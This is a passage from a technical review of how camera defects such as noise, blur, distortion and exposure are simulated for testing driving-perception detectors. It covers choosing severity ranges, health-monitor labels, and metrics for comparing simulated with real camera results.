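Chen and colleagues leave out chromatic aberration, coma, astigmatism and flare, so their simulator can't vary the strength of those defects. Better calibration of one effect also doesn't guarantee a better image. When they reconstructed two real scenes, switching off the calibrated defocus slightly raised PSNR, from 8.4 to 8.5 dB in one and from 9.5 to 9.6 dB in the other.

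### Choosing the range

The camera's specification gives the outer limits: the highest temperature and gain, the longest exposure, and the tolerances of the lens. EMVA 1288 lets a manufacturer publish typical values, measurements of one camera, or guaranteed limits, as long as the datasheet identifies which. A tester needs the guaranteed limits, since typical values are a poor guide to the worst camera in a fleet.

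Recordings from vehicles show how often each condition occurs. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in good light, 5% in dim light and 40% in near darkness, and these conditions make up 90%, 9% and 1% of encounters. Its overall miss rate is 2.65%, whereas a benchmark that weights the three conditions equally would give 15.7%. The 1% of encounters in near darkness still account for 15% of all misses, so they are worth testing separately.

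In *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera-Radar Datasets*, Morales and Habibi (2025) set defect strength on a scale from 0 to 100%. They describe 100% as the strongest realistic distortion but give no measurement to support this. It is also unclear whether 100% enters their formulas as 1 or as 100. If it is 1, the blur kernel is 3 pixels wide and overexposure multiplies brightness by 4. If it is 100, the kernel is 201 pixels wide and the factor is 301.

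Within the range, a sweep should continue until the detector fails. Doubling or halving the light at each step covers a wide range quickly, and finer steps can then locate the failure. If the detector fails at 8 electrons and the camera's darkest specified scene gives 30, the safety margin is a factor of almost 4. Becker and colleagues note that some detectors perform well through all five benchmark levels and then decline sharply, so the sweep may have to go beyond those levels.

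In *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, Aher (2026) increased the severity of twelve defects from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on KITTI images and defined failure as a 20% drop in the mAP of a small YOLOv8 detector. Five defects never caused a failure: defocus, glare, vignetting, sensor noise and wrong exposure. Because the severity scale has no physical units, we can't tell whether the detector was robust to these defects or their maximum severity was too low.

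The defocus scale looks faulty, because mAP tended to rise as the blur setting increased. The program divides the blur at each pixel by the largest blur in the image, and its formula gives very large values for pixels with a depth near zero. With a constant of 0.01 in the formula and the focus at half the depth range, an object at 0.3 of the range gets only about 1% of the maximum blur. Most objects may therefore have stayed sharp at every setting.

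### Combined defects

Real defects often occur together because they share a cause. At night, a camera lengthens its exposure, raises its gain or does both, so blur and noise depend on each other. For the road at 10 lux and a point that moves at 750 pixels per second, the choices are:

| Exposure time | Electrons at mid-grey | SNR | Length of blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 15 | 3.1 | 3.8 pixels |
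| 10 ms | 30 | 4.8 | 7.5 pixels |
| 30 ms | 90 | 9.0 | 22.5 pixels |

A program that draws noise and blur independently would also produce an SNR of 3 with 22 pixels of blur, a combination this camera could record only on a darker road. The tester should instead vary the light and the speed, let the exposure controller determine the settings, and simulate blur before noise.

This also keeps the number of tests manageable. There are 85,550 ways to combine two of the 59 programs, counting both orders and five levels for each program. The order matters, and Becker and colleagues recommend that testers always report it.

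Aher's training images combine up to two defects with independent strengths. The program never pairs extreme glare with very low light, which it treats as incompatible, but oncoming headlights on an unlit road produce both. In Liu, Shah and Wandell's simulated night scene, such glare hid a motorcyclist.

### Health labels from operator settings

Aher ran the sweep to test a camera-health monitor, a network that looks at one image and estimates how reliable the camera is. The health score is

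*H* = Πᵢ (1 − *s*ᵢ)^*k*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the strength of defect *i* from 0 to 1. The exponent *k*ᵢ, which Aher chose, runs from 0.76 for compression to 1.84 for a blocked lens. During training, *s*ᵢ is the setting of the program that made the defect. The monitor's average error of 0.064 therefore measures how well it recovers this formula, not how well it judges a real camera.

Aher reports that the monitor warned before the detector failed for all seven defects that caused a failure, by 0.47 units of strength on average. Much of this lead follows from the formula. The monitor warns when *H* drops below 0.8, which happens at a strength between 0.11 and 0.25 for a single defect, so it warns before any detector that fails at a higher strength. The monitor also warned about all five defects that never made the detector fail. For compression, it warned at a strength of 0.1 or less, where its own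 label is at least 0.92, which counts as healthy. On real photographs it distinguished fog, rain and snow with 84.2% balanced accuracy, but this tests the type of defect and not its strength. Aher acknowledges that a proper calibration would need real recordings with measured visibility, lens dirt, light and detector performance.

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies the same kind of label to driving video. The dataset has ten clean clips of about four seconds and 600 altered ones, covering twelve defects at strengths of 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75. A baseline network's health estimates correlated only 0.34 with the labels. For sensor noise the correlation was −0.16, so the network tended to give noisier clips slightly higher health estimates. The H.264 compression of the stored clips may have removed some of the noise.

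The baseline gave clean clips an average health of 0.38, and two clean night clips scored below 0.2. Aher treats these low scores as false alarms, but the "clean" label is also questionable for the night clips. The camera typically shot at 1/40 of a second and ISO 1600 at night, so these clips contain real noise and probably real motion blur, even though their labelled defect strength is zero. Measuring noise in electrons and blur in pixels would have captured both.

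DRIVE-C stores the settings behind each altered clip, such as the exposure shift, blur kernel and JPEG quality, so a tester can replace the levels with more meaningful quantities. But it has no object labels, and each clip contains only one added defect. A tester can use it to check whether a monitor responds to a known change, but would need to add bounding boxes to find the strength at which a detector fails.

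## Testing a simulated camera against a real one

A tester checks a simulated camera's physical fidelity by comparing measurements of its images with measurements of a real camera's images, and its functional fidelity by running a perception system on both sets.

Even when a simulated camera's measurements are close to the real camera's, a detector may give different results on their images. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) show in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* that a network's output is certain to match only if the real and simulated pixels differ by less than the network can tolerate for that image. This limit is usually unknown for a large detector, and it can be tiny, because some changes too small for people to see completely alter a network's output.

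### A real box and its simulated copy

The most thorough check of the ISET tools against measurements comes from Stanford University. For *Validation of Physics-Based Image Systems Simulation With 3-D Scenes*, Lyu, Goossens and colleagues (2022) built a Cornell box, an open-fronted box with one red and one green wall that graphics researchers use to compare renderings with reality. They measured the spectrum of its lamp and the reflectance of its walls, then modelled the box in software and photographed the real one with a Google Pixel 4a phone.

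The phone's lens design is secret, but a "black-box" file shows where each ray of light leaves the lens without revealing the glass inside. The team traced 128,561 rays through this file and fitted polynomials to the results. They compared only raw data, because the phone's ISP is proprietary too.

| Quantity | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vignetting | Loss of light from the image centre to 3 mm out on the sensor | About 60% simulated, 70% real |
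| Blur | Edges 0.3 and 0.5 metres away, with the camera focused on each in turn | Agreement within a few per cent |
| Noise | Standard deviation in 500 evenly lit patches of 10 × 10 pixels | Close agreement from dark to bright |
| Colour | 24 colour patches under three lamps | Within 8.9%, after a fitted correction |
| Light reflected between surfaces | Grey patches placed near the red or green wall | Close agreement, after scaling by one factor |
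| Sensor gain | Measured value and the manufacturer's | 1.8% apart |

The vignetting error is larger in relative terms than in percentage points. If 40% of the light remains at the edge of the simulated image and 30% at the edge of the real one, the simulated edge receives a third more light, and its SNR is about 15% too high where shot noise dominates. Lyu and colleagues suspect the error arises because the black-box file omits the tiny lenses on top of the sensor's pixels. They used the measured vignetting in their later comparisons, so those comparisons don't test the predicted value.

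The colour result also depends on a correction. The published filter curves gave a substantial mismatch, which the team reduced by fitting a gain for each channel and the leakage between channels. They calculated the 8.9% on the same data they used for the fit. A separate test with a smaller chart, three lamps and eight camera positions is stronger evidence, and its simulated values were also close to the real ones.

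### NVIDIA's checks of calibration and colour

In *Validating NVIDIA DRIVE Sim Camera Models*, NVIDIA describes how it tested the simulated cameras in its driving simulator. Its engineers filmed a checkerboard with each of a car's twelve cameras and used a calibration program to fit a curve describing each lens's distortion. They built simulated cameras from these curves, rendered the same checkerboards and ran the calibration program again on the rendered images. The real and simulated curves differed most for the front fisheye camera, by 0.58% of its field of view, which would be 1.1 degrees for a lens that covers 190 degrees.

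This test is partly circular because the simulator received the lens curve as an input. Recovering the curve shows that the software applies it correctly, but not that it describes the lens completely. A second test depends less on the calibration program. The engineers recreated a laboratory with 22 printed marker charts and compared where the markers' corners appeared in real and simulated images. The corners were on average 1.4 pixels apart with the slower, more accurate renderer and 1.62 pixels apart with the real-time one. NVIDIA accepts up to 2 pixels when it calibrates real cameras.

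To test colour, the engineers photographed a chart and compared each patch's brightness and colour with the simulated values. They first divided all values by those of one reference patch, so the test can't reveal an error in overall brightness. NVIDIA reports a close match but says that its measure of colour difference reflects how people see colour, and that the effect on neural networks still needs testing. It also notes that no standard defines an acceptable error for a simulated sensor.

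Both teams worked in laboratories with simple test objects. NVIDIA's checkerboard moved, but neither team compared real and simulated motion blur, rolling shutter, flicker or dirt on the lens. Lyu and colleagues list fog, translucent materials and retroreflective surfaces as future work. Road signs and number plates are retroreflective, so a scene lit by headlights depends on materials that the box didn't contain.

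### Using a detector as the judge

Outdoors, a tester can rarely rebuild a scene closely enough to compare pixels. Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022), in *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, compare a detector's results on objects in similar surroundings instead. Their test objects were red and green cones 3.8 cm tall, on the course of a small self-driving vehicle. The method has six steps:

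1. Choose a labelled cone in the real images and cut out a patch around it, here 120 × 120 pixels.
2. Compare the labelled boxes in this patch with those in the patches around all other cones, real and simulated. The similarity is the IoU of the labelled areas.
3. Keep every patch with a similarity of at least 0.8. This gives a real group and a simulated group with cones of similar size and arrangement.
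4. Run the detector and record the IoU between each central cone's predicted and labelled boxes.
5. Measure how far the two groups of IoU values differ, using the Wasserstein distance.
6. Repeat for every cone that has a match in the other dataset, and average the distances.

For two groups of equal size, the Wasserstein distance is the average absolute difference between their values, paired in sorted order. If the real values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and the simulated ones are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the differences are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, which average to 0.13. The detectors in the study had an average IoU of around 0.8, so a distance of 0.08 would be about a tenth of that average.

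The method also gives an overlap fraction, the share of real cones with at least one simulated match. A small distance means little if the overlap is also small. When Elmquist and colleagues compared the real laboratory with a simulated hallway, fewer than 20% of the green cones had a match, and crowded arrangements were the hardest to match.

How closely the simulated camera appeared to match the real one depended on the detector used to compare them. A copy of YOLOv5 trained on real images performed almost equally well on real and simulated images, but a copy trained on simulated images performed very differently on the same two sets. Because a simulator that suits one network may not suit another, a tester should use the detector that will run in the vehicle.

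To measure how much results differ by chance, the team split the real laboratory images into three sets of 100 and compared them with each other, then did the same with the simulated images. With the detector trained on real images, real and simulated sets differed about as little as two real sets did. With the other detector, simulated sets differed little from each other but greatly from the real sets. That detector also gave quite different results in the real laboratory and the real hallway, so its unstable behaviour on real images may explain some of the gap.

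Comparing groups of cones makes the result less sensitive to small errors in the camera's position or angle. The team rendered the laboratory twice with the same simulated camera, with random errors of about 1 degree and 1 cm in its pose. Matching the cones one by one gave a clearly larger difference than comparing groups.

The grouping uses only the labels, so two matched cones may differ in lighting or sharpness. Allowing these differences is useful for measuring a defect's effect, but the tester has to match the defect's strength separately. This simulator left out noise and blur, so the good result with the detector trained on real images doesn't validate any simulation of those defects.

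### Instance Performance Difference

If each real object has a known simulated counterpart, a tester can compare them directly. Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, define the metric of that name as

IPD = (1/*N*) Σᵢ |IoUᵢ(real) − IoUᵢ(simulated)|

where *N* is the number of pairs and IoUᵢ compares the labelled box of object *i* with the predicted box that fits it best. The IPD is 0 if the detector outlines every object equally well in both images. Average precision can't show this, because a detector may earn the same score on two datasets by succeeding on different objects.

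Chen and Negrut tested the metric on photographs of an imitation lunar landscape and two simulated versions of it. One version used the Principled model, a general-purpose formula for how surfaces reflect light, and the other used the Hapke model, which planetary scientists apply to the Moon. Shadows hide some rocks in the photographs, so a program had to match the simulated rocks to the real ones. Chen and Negrut then trained one YOLOv5 detector on each dataset.

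| Detector's training images | Principled and Hapke | Real and Hapke | Real and Principled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | not reported | 0.315 | 0.226 |
| Principled | 0.051 | not reported | 0.381 |
| Hapke | 0.026 | 0.464 | not reported |

The detector trained on real photographs gave the Principled images a lower IPD, so Chen and Negrut judge them more realistic. But an average difference of 0.226 is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The detectors trained on simulated images behaved almost identically on the two simulated datasets and very differently on the photographs. Something other than the reflection model probably causes most of the gap between the simulated images and the photographs.

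Part of the IPD may come from differences in labelling, because people drew the boxes on the photographs by hand while the simulator generated its own. The study also didn't compare repeated real photographs with each other, which would have shown how much of the 0.226 is ordinary variation. The formula removes the sign of each difference, so a tester should also report the average with the signs kept, which shows whether the simulation is too easy or too hard.

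### The sim-to-real correlation coefficient

Some developers mainly want to know whether the system that wins in simulation will also win in reality. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, introduced a correlation coefficient for this purpose. If system *i* scores *x*ᵢ in simulation and *y*ᵢ in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all systems,

*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)(*y*ᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(*x*ᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(*y*ᵢ − ȳ)² )

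A correlation coefficient of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) list the coefficient among the standard measures in their survey, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*.

Kadian and colleagues scanned a real room and ran nine navigation systems for a small robot in both the room and its simulated copy. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. The simulated robots had learned to slide along walls after a collision, which a real robot can't do. After the team disabled sliding, the correlation rose to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short paths, it rose from 0.603 to 0.875, but the simulation still ranked 5 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order.

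With nine systems, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. The team also chose the settings that gave the highest correlation for these systems in this room, so the correlation may be lower with other systems or in other rooms. Matching the scene also matters. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between a general simulation benchmark and results on real robots, compared with 0.895 for a simulation built to match the real tests.

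Simulated scores can correlate highly with real ones and still be consistently wrong. If three detectors score 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on real images and 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 on simulated ones, *r* is exactly 1, although the simulation overstates every score by at least 0.30. The coefficient also doesn't directly measure ranking errors, so *SimFoundry* (2026) adds a second measure. For each system, it finds the others that the simulation ranks on the wrong side of it and takes the largest difference between that system's real score and any of theirs. It then averages these differences over all systems, so swapping two systems with nearly equal real scores adds little to the result.

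Averaging over several defects can hide poor simulations of some of them. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested segmentation networks on images altered with ImageNet-C's filters and on real street photographs taken in bad conditions. Average scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.759, and the team concludes that the filters are a reliable stand-in overall. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and only 0.270 between the brightness filter and real night scenes. Scores on simulated frost predicted scores in real fog better than scores on simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. Networks that are good in general tend to do well on both simulated and real images, so a high correlation doesn't prove that a filter reproduces the defect it is named after.

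The coefficient is even less informative when a tester applies it to one detector at several defect levels, because the real and simulated scores usually both fall as the defect gets worse. Suppose AP at four levels of blur is 0.60, 0.58, 0.50 and 0.20 on real images and 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10 on simulated ones. The correlation is 0.93, but if the detector needs an AP of 0.45, it fails at the third level on simulated images and only at the fourth on real ones.

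### Equal averages, different failures

Suppose a scene contains 100 objects, and a detector misses 20 of them in the real images and 20 in the simulated ones. Recall is 0.80 in both cases, which looks like a perfect match. But only 4 of the missed objects are the same:

| | Found in simulated images | Missed in simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Found in real images | 64 | 16 |
| Missed in real images | 16 | 4 |

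If the misses in the two sets were independent, the expected overlap would also be 100 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 4. The simulation has the right failure rate but gives no information about which objects the detector will miss with the real camera. An engineer studying the 20 simulated misses would be studying 16 objects that the detector finds with the real camera.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Researchers already use it to compare the mistakes of people and neural networks, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain. If *p* is the observed share of objects with the same outcome and *q* the share expected by chance,

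κ = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Here *p* is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and *q* is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so κ is 0. If 16 of the 20 missed objects had been the same in both, *p* would be 0.92 and κ would be 0.75. When both miss rates are equal, a κ of 0.75 would match a simulation that copied 75% of the real outcomes and drew the rest at random.

A precise estimate of kappa requires many objects. In a simulation by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. Kappa also can't be high if the miss rates differ much. If the detector misses only 5 objects in the simulated images, and all 5 are among the 20 it misses in the real images, kappa is only 0.35. A tester should therefore report both miss rates along with kappa.

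### A paired test for one defect

To validate one simulated defect, a tester needs the same scene with the real defect and with its simulated counterpart. Porav and colleagues came close to this with their two-lens rig for water, but they didn't match the drops. Noise in dim light is easier to control, and the test could work as follows:

1. Arrange ten objects, such as mannequins and model vehicles, in a hall with adjustable lamps. Fix the camera on a stand and lock its focus, exposure time, gain and white balance.
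2. Take 64 raw images in bright light without clipping, and average them. This cuts the random noise to an eighth and gives a clean source image.
3. Dim the lamps to a measured level and take 100 real images. Repeat at several levels, including one where the detector misses about half of the objects.
4. Darken the clean image by the measured factor and add noise 100 times, using a calibration from other photographs. Run the real and simulated raw images through the same ISP.
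5. Run the same detector at its normal confidence threshold on all the images, with one set of labels.
6. For each object, compare how often the detector finds it in the real images and in the simulated ones.
7. Repeat with 40 arrangements, for a total of 400 objects.

The simulation starts from a photograph taken with the same camera, so the real and simulated images share the lens, the objects and the labels. Any remaining difference comes from the noise model or from an unnoticed change in the setup. A rendered scene would add errors in shape, texture and lighting, so it belongs in a separate, later test. The simulator should also use the camera's measured fixed-pattern noise and hot pixels, which may affect the same object in all 100 real images.

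One image per object wouldn't be enough. If noise makes the detector find a mannequin only half the time, its results on one real image and one simulated image will differ half the time, even if the simulation is perfect. With ten images of each kind, chance alone makes the two detection rates differ by an average of 0.18. With 100 of each, the average difference falls to 0.06.

The tester can measure this baseline by taking a second set of 100 real images at each level, preferably on another day after resetting the lamps. Suppose detection rates in the two real sets differ by 0.05 on average. If real and simulated rates differ by 0.06, the simulated images differ from the real ones about as much as the two real sets differ from each other. If they differ by 0.20, the noise model has an error that affects this detector. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester should resample whole arrangements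 rather than individual objects, because objects in one image share the same light.

The test also needs a simulation that ought to fail, such as a filter that adds ordinary Gaussian noise with the same average strength. If the filter does as well as the calibrated model, either the test is too small to tell them apart or this detector doesn't respond to the difference.

The same plan works for other defects if the tester can set their strength on the real camera. Turning the focus ring by known amounts produces defocus, and movement along a motorised rail at a known speed produces motion blur. For motion blur, the tester has to trigger every image at the same point on the rail, or a change of position will look like an error in the simulation.

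Even when a network's hits and misses match on real and simulated images, their causes can differ. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real driving images with generated copies. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would shift a network's output by a set amount, and mapped the pixels involved. In 426 of 2,880 cases, the copy ranked well on appearance and output, but the maps differed strongly. For example, the pixels that most affect a steering network might be in the lane markings of the real image but in the sky of the copy.

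The ranks are relative to the other cases in the benchmark, so 426 isn't a count of failed simulations. For two of the three networks, two ways of making the maps also gave different rankings of the image generators. The result is still a good reason to run the paired test at several defect levels, because a simulation that matches at one level for the wrong reason is less likely to match at all of them.

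### Fidelity for a purpose

How closely a simulated camera must match the real one depends on what the test is meant to decide. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners who test self-driving systems at nine companies in six countries. They describe the practitioners' view of simulation fidelity as "purpose-dependent rather than absolute". A simulator good enough for testing route planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, which the practitioners found particularly hard to simulate. Lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour take a lot of work to reproduce, and perception errors carry over into planning and control.

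The practitioners knew of no reliable way to decide when they had enough evidence from all these tests. Seven of the nine came from the researchers' own contacts, and the study records what they said rather than what their companies do, so it can't show how common these views are.

Cheng and colleagues suggest making the purpose explicit by counting a difference between real and simulated results only if it affects safety. If the detector misses a pedestrian 200 metres ahead of a slow car in only one of the two images, the difference is harmless, but at 20 metres it could be critical.

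For the noise test, a developer choosing between two detectors needs a simulation that ranks them correctly, even if it slightly overstates how well both perform. An engineer setting the lowest light level at which a car may drive itself needs accurate simulated detection rates at that level, especially for nearby pedestrians.

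## Which parts of the camera model change detector results

A complete camera model takes a lot of work to build, and some of its parts may not affect the detector. Researchers can find out which parts do by changing one at a time and repeating the same perception task. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) reports tests of this kind for cone detection in a laboratory and for the segmentation of street scenes.

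The journal version, *Synthetic image generation for robot simulation* (2023), distinguishes functional fidelity ("realism") from sensitivity. Sensitivity is how much the results change when the simulation changes, whether or not the change brings the simulation closer to reality. A detector can therefore be very sensitive to an effect that the real camera doesn't produce.

### Cones in a laboratory

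The baseline simulation imitated the camera of a small self-driving vehicle. Its lens model reproduced the real lens's distortion to within 1%, and the simulation copied the colour cast of the real images, which lacked correct white balance. Elmquist and colleagues then changed one part of the camera model at a time. They trained the detector YOLOv5 Nano on real images and compared its results on each simulated version with its results on real images, using the groups of similar cones from their validation method.

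| Part | Baseline | Changed version | Effect on functional fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens shape | Distortion fitted to the real lens | No distortion | Much worse |
| Lens shape | Distortion fitted to the real lens | Simpler model with one setting | Slightly better |
| Colour | Colour cast of the real camera | Correct white balance | Small |
| Brightness | As rendered | Matched to real images | Small |
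| Noise | None | Gaussian, standard deviation 0.01 | Small |
| Demosaicing | None | Colour mosaic, then demosaicing | Small |
| Rendering | Four rays per pixel | One ray per pixel | Small |
| Lamps | 20 | 1 | Slightly better |
| Floor | Reflects the cones | No reflections | Small |

The ranking of the simulated versions changed when Elmquist and colleagues trained a new detector on each one and tested it on real images. The version with correct white balance now gave the worst result, because the detector had learned cone colours that the real camera didn't record. For most other versions, a detector's results on its own simulated images and on real ones differed by 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They consider this difference too large to trust such a detector in reality.

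No version came as close to the real images as EPE-GAN, a generative network that learns to make rendered images look like real photographs. Elmquist and colleagues conclude that the appearance of the scene matters more than most details of the camera. This is plausible, but EPE-GAN doesn't separate the two, because it was trained on photographs from the real camera and could copy that camera's colours and sharpness along with the room's textures.

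### Geometric lens distortion

Geometric distortion moves points in the image without blurring them. Most game engines render a pinhole camera, which has none. A point at an angle *θ* from the lens axis appears at a distance of *f* tan *θ* from the image centre, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Wide-angle lenses place points at the edge closer to the centre than this. The radial model describes the difference with a polynomial:

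*r*′ = *r* (1 + *k*₁*r*² + *k*₂*r*⁴ + …)

Here *r* is the distance from the centre in the pinhole image, divided by *f*, and *r*′ is the same distance in the distorted image. Calibration software finds the coefficients *k* from photographs of a checkerboard. The simpler model in the table has one setting, an angle *ω*:

*r*′ = arctan(2*r* tan(*ω*/2)) / *ω*

Distortion changes the shape and size of objects. Suppose a lens covers 90 degrees from left to right and places each point at a distance of *f θ* from the centre, with *θ* in radians. Near the left or right edge, it makes a small ball look 0.90 times as wide as it is tall. A pinhole camera with the same horizontal view makes the ball look 1.41 times as wide as tall, and makes objects at the centre 21% smaller than the lens does. Leaving out distortion therefore affects every object in a wide-angle image, which probably explains why this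 omission had the largest effect on the cone detector.

To distort a rendered image, a program calculates where each pixel of the new image lies in the original and copies the colour from there. The original must show a wider view than the final image, or the corners will be empty, and it needs extra resolution because the copying blurs fine detail. The program should add sensor noise afterwards, since the copying would smooth it. It should also distort each object's mask and draw a new box around the distorted mask, because the old box may no longer fit.

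This method can't produce a 190-degree fisheye image from one pinhole image, because tan *θ* grows without limit as *θ* approaches 90 degrees. A ray tracer avoids this by tracing each pixel's ray along the direction from which the real lens would receive light. Other programs render the scene onto the six faces of a cube around the camera and combine the images.

A distortion error too small to affect a bounding box can still cause an error in a distance estimate. If a camera with a focal length of 1,500 pixels is mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road, the point where a car's tyres touch the road 50 metres away appears 45 pixels below the horizon. If distortion moves that point up by one pixel, the estimated distance becomes 51.1 metres. The average corner error of 1.4 pixels in NVIDIA's simulated laboratory would therefore matter more to a program that measures distance than to one that only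 draws boxes.

### Street scenes from a video game

For the second task, Elmquist and colleagues compared 24,966 images from the game GTA V with 2,389 real images from Cityscapes. They changed the finished game images because they couldn't alter the game's scenes or renderer. They used a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes to measure how closely each version matched the real images.

EPE-GAN again gave detector results closest to those on real images, followed by a version whose average colour balance matched Cityscapes. Matching the brightness as well didn't improve the results further. Adding noise or lens distortion made them less similar to the real-image results. But the distortion came from the laboratory camera, so the test doesn't show whether modelling the Cityscapes lens would help.

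These changes had little effect on a network trained on the original game images. Its measured differences stayed below 0.02 for every version except EPE-GAN.

Colour matching made the simulated images better for testing one network but worse for training. Networks trained on the matched images behaved less similarly on simulated and real images than a network trained on the original game images did.

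### Limits of the noise and demosaicing results

Elmquist and colleagues write that noise "could have been ignored" for these two applications. Both used bright scenes, and the estimated noise in the real images was less than half a grey level out of 255, so adding more noise than that could only have made the simulation less realistic.

The added noise was also weak, with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels. That is an eighth of ImageNet-C's weakest setting. The test used the same independent Gaussian noise everywhere, so it also leaves out stripes, hot pixels, colour casts and the blotches that a denoiser leaves. It provides little evidence about cameras in the dark, where Yoshimura and colleagues improved detection by matching the noise in their training images.

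The demosaicing test has a similar limit. It started from clean rendered colours, so demosaicing could soften edges but had no noise to spread between pixels. The team didn't know which demosaicing method the real camera used, so they chose a standard one. The journal version therefore treats noise and demosaicing as tests of sensitivity only, and recommends checking them again for other tasks.

The brightness test didn't simulate a wrong exposure either. It adjusted each finished image with

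*I*′ = (*I* − *m*ₛ) · *σ*ᵣ/*σ*ₛ + *m*ᵣ

where *m* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of pixel values in the simulated (s) and real (r) images. This made the images slightly darker, but it can't recreate the noise of underexposure or the highlights that a long exposure would clip. The study also left out motion blur and lens blur.

### Transfer between datasets

In *Neural Network Generalization*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) examined many of the same camera parts by training the detector Mask R-CNN on one kind of image and testing it on another. They trained it without pretraining, on 3,000 images at a time. They used three real driving datasets and three simulated ones, including ISETAuto, which they made with the ISET tools. The table gives AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

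| Training images | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on ISETAuto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (real) | 0.895 | 0.254 | 0.353 | 0.254 |
| BDD (real) | 0.675 | 0.695 | 0.661 | 0.598 |
| Cityscapes (real) | 0.647 | 0.423 | 0.696 | 0.482 |
| SYNTHIA (simulated) | 0.307 | 0.199 | 0.238 | 0.274 |
| Synscapes (simulated) | 0.389 | 0.306 | 0.416 | 0.309 |
| ISETAuto (simulated) | 0.617 | 0.473 | 0.586 | 0.799 |

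A detector trained on ISETAuto scored 0.617 on KITTI, not far below the 0.647 and 0.675 of detectors trained on the other two real datasets. On BDD, the detector trained on ISETAuto did better than those trained on KITTI or Cityscapes. The gap between simulated and real images was therefore about as large as the gap between two real datasets.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the camera, because the datasets also differ in their streets, traffic and labels. KITTI, for example, labels only cars at least 25 pixels tall, so a detector trained on it may ignore the small cars that other datasets count. One number may also be a copying error, because the paper gives exactly 0.2543 for the KITTI-trained detector when tested on BDD and when tested on ISETAuto.

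In further tests, Liu and colleagues changed one camera setting at a time and kept the simulated scenes the same. The choice of colour filters hardly affected detector scores. They trained and tested detectors on 10-bit raw data from every combination of a monochrome sensor, a Bayer sensor and a sensor with one red and three clear filters, and all scored between 0.786 and 0.795. The test covered only cars, which a network can recognise by shape. Traffic lights would be harder to read without colour.

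Pixel size mattered more. Because the sensor's overall size was fixed, larger pixels gave a coarser image. For detectors trained on simulated images and tested on Cityscapes, AP fell from 0.575 with 1.5-micrometre pixels to 0.450 with 6-micrometre pixels. For BDD, which has lower resolution, 3-micrometre pixels worked best. Detectors also performed well when pixels were half the size of those used in training, but poorly when they were larger than those used in training.

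### Bit depth, exposure and gamma

The most striking result concerns bit depth. Here the detector trained and tested on the same kind of image:

| Sensor data | AP |
|---|---|
| Monochrome, 8 bits, raw | 0.786 |
| Monochrome, 10 bits, raw | 0.786 |
| Colour, 8 bits, raw | 0.375 |
| Colour, 8 bits, demosaiced | 0.800 |
| Colour, 10 bits, raw | 0.790 |
| Colour, 16 bits, raw | 0.792 |

The simulated sensor has a dynamic range of 55 dB, or about 560 to 1. Ten bits provide 1,024 levels, enough to cover that range, so it makes sense that 16 bits brought almost no improvement. Eight bits provide only 256 levels, which leaves few to represent a car in shadow.

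The missing levels can't explain the score of 0.375, because demosaicing the 8-bit data raised the score to 0.800 without adding information, and 8-bit monochrome data reached 0.786. The detector must have failed to use information that was present in the raw colour data. The paper doesn't establish why. The result is a reason for caution about training on 8-bit raw mosaics, but it doesn't mean that switching a finished camera from ten bits to eight would halve detection.

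Changing the bit depth after training made detection worse. A detector trained on 10-bit raw colour data scored 0.718 on 16-bit data and 0.213 on 8-bit data. *RAWild* (2026) found the same weakness in newer detectors trained on raw data.

Liu and colleagues compared three exposure methods. The global method set exposure from the whole frame, so a bright sky could leave the road too dark. The centre-weighted method set it from the area in front of the car, and the bracketing method took exposures of 2, 4 and 8 milliseconds. Detectors scored 0.69 to 0.71 on globally exposed images, no matter which method they had trained on, and 0.77 to 0.79 on images from the other two methods.

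Detectors did about equally well with a range of gamma exponents, as long as the training and test images used the same one. Detectors trained with one exponent and tested with another did well when the two were 0.2 and 0.3, but poorly when they were 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.3 and 1. On an eight-bit scale, mid-grey is 215 with an exponent of 0.1, 181 with 0.2, 152 with 0.3 and 46 with 1.

A detector can fail because an image differs from its training data or because the image has lost information, and retraining helps to distinguish the two causes. A different gamma leaves most of the information in the image, so a retrained detector recovers. Too short an exposure loses information in the shadows, and retraining on such images brought almost no recovery. A test with retrained detectors can therefore miss a tone-curve error that would cause failures in a car already on the road, whose detector has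 not been retrained for it.

### Agreement between the two studies

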